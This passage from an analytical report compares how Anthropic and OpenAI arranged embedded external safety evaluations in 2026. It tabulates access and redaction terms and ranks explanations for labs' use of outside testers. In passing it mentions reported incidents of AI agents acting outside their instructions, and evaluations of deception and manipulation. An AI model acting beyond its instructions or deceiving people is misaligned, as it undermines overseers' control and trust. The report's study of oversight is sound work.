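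Again, some companies had acted before the government published anything. The accord can't have prompted the METR exercise in February, and both chief executives made their pledges more than two weeks before the accord, though they may have known it was coming. Syzov (2026), in a Ukrainian report on Anthropic's arrangement, says companies also faced stronger calls for independent checks because news had come out every week or two since late August of AI agents acting outside their instructions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the final checkpoint could not have caught recent incidents, because they arose much earlier in development.

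Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a reason for external testing that none of the companies had stated so clearly in 2023. Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, because some information would help attackers or competitors. It therefore lets outsiders see the material and report their conclusions. Even a rich company that could hire its own experts has this reason to use outsiders, since an employee's assurance would not serve the same purpose.

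OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The two companies' terms differ considerably:

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **People and time** | Six people, as part of a promise of ongoing access | Six from Apollo Research for four months; Transluce for six weeks |
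| **Access** | Laptops, office space and internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams have | What each agreed assessment needs, such as checkpoints, training data or monitoring records |
| **Conversations with staff** | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo Research can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
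| **Redactions** | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture; no veto | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable (Apollo Research's terms) |
| **Comment on redactions** | METR can say whether it thinks they were justified | Apollo Research can explain how they affect its conclusions |

Syzov describes the terms at Anthropic. Most of the details about OpenAI come from company statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the length of its own project, a review of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

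Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. ARC had no such right in 2023, and the public learned of the limits on its GPT-4 test because OpenAI chose to disclose them. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers said that OpenAI's new safety programme fell far short of what the company had promised. Mowshowitz agrees that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge, but welcomes it because nobody forced OpenAI to do it. He notes that OpenAI presented it as a way to honour the White House accord and did not mention the pledge.

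The government has since added deadlines. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX and Nvidia have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The promise is still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

### How well each explanation holds up

Concern about dangerous capabilities explains the differences best. It accounts for OpenAI's and Anthropic's use of outside specialists and for Google's attention to Gemini Ultra. The companies gave this reason at the time, and their later outside testing focused more on dangerous capabilities as models became more capable. This concern does not fully explain the testing of DALL-E 2 or the decision to use outsiders instead of hiring more staff.

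Competition is the second-strongest explanation, and it can account for how long testing lasted but not for who started first. The evidence that it shortened testing is employees' testimony about Bard, and the complaint about o3 suggests that the same thing happened at another company. Competition can also encourage testing, since Altman made his pledge in response to Anthropic's.

The third explanation is government pressure, which came too late to have started the testing at three of the four companies but probably influenced Google's. Its effect is hard to distinguish from that of DeepMind researchers' own concerns, because the merger, their paper and the commitments all came within about three months, before any documented outside testing of Gemini. Shevlane and colleagues list persuasion and deception among the dangerous capabilities, and leave ordinary bias to existing tests. Google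 tested persuasion and deception itself, while the outside groups worked on weapons, hacking, replication and risks to society, which are four of the five subjects in the commitments. So the commitments probably shaped what Google asked outside testers to do, even if its researchers had already persuaded it to use them. This evidence is only suggestive, since Google had cared about bias long before 2023.

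Confidence in internal review ranks fourth among the explanations. It plausibly explains Google's late start, and LaMDA supports it because competition can't explain that case. With Bard, Google may have kept red teaming internal out of habit or to save time, and the public evidence is consistent with either motive.

Personal ties may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic chose ARC, but their influence can't be separated from that of ARC's unusual expertise, and they explain little else. The form of release is the weakest explanation for which developers used outside testers. It better explains why Meta delayed one model and why testers of open-weight models should not rely on a model's refusals.

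None of the six explanations accounts well for the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. Both companies worry about the same dangers, compete for the same customers, signed the same accord and work with METR. Their leaders still settled on quite different terms, perhaps because they disagreed about how much outsiders should be allowed to see.
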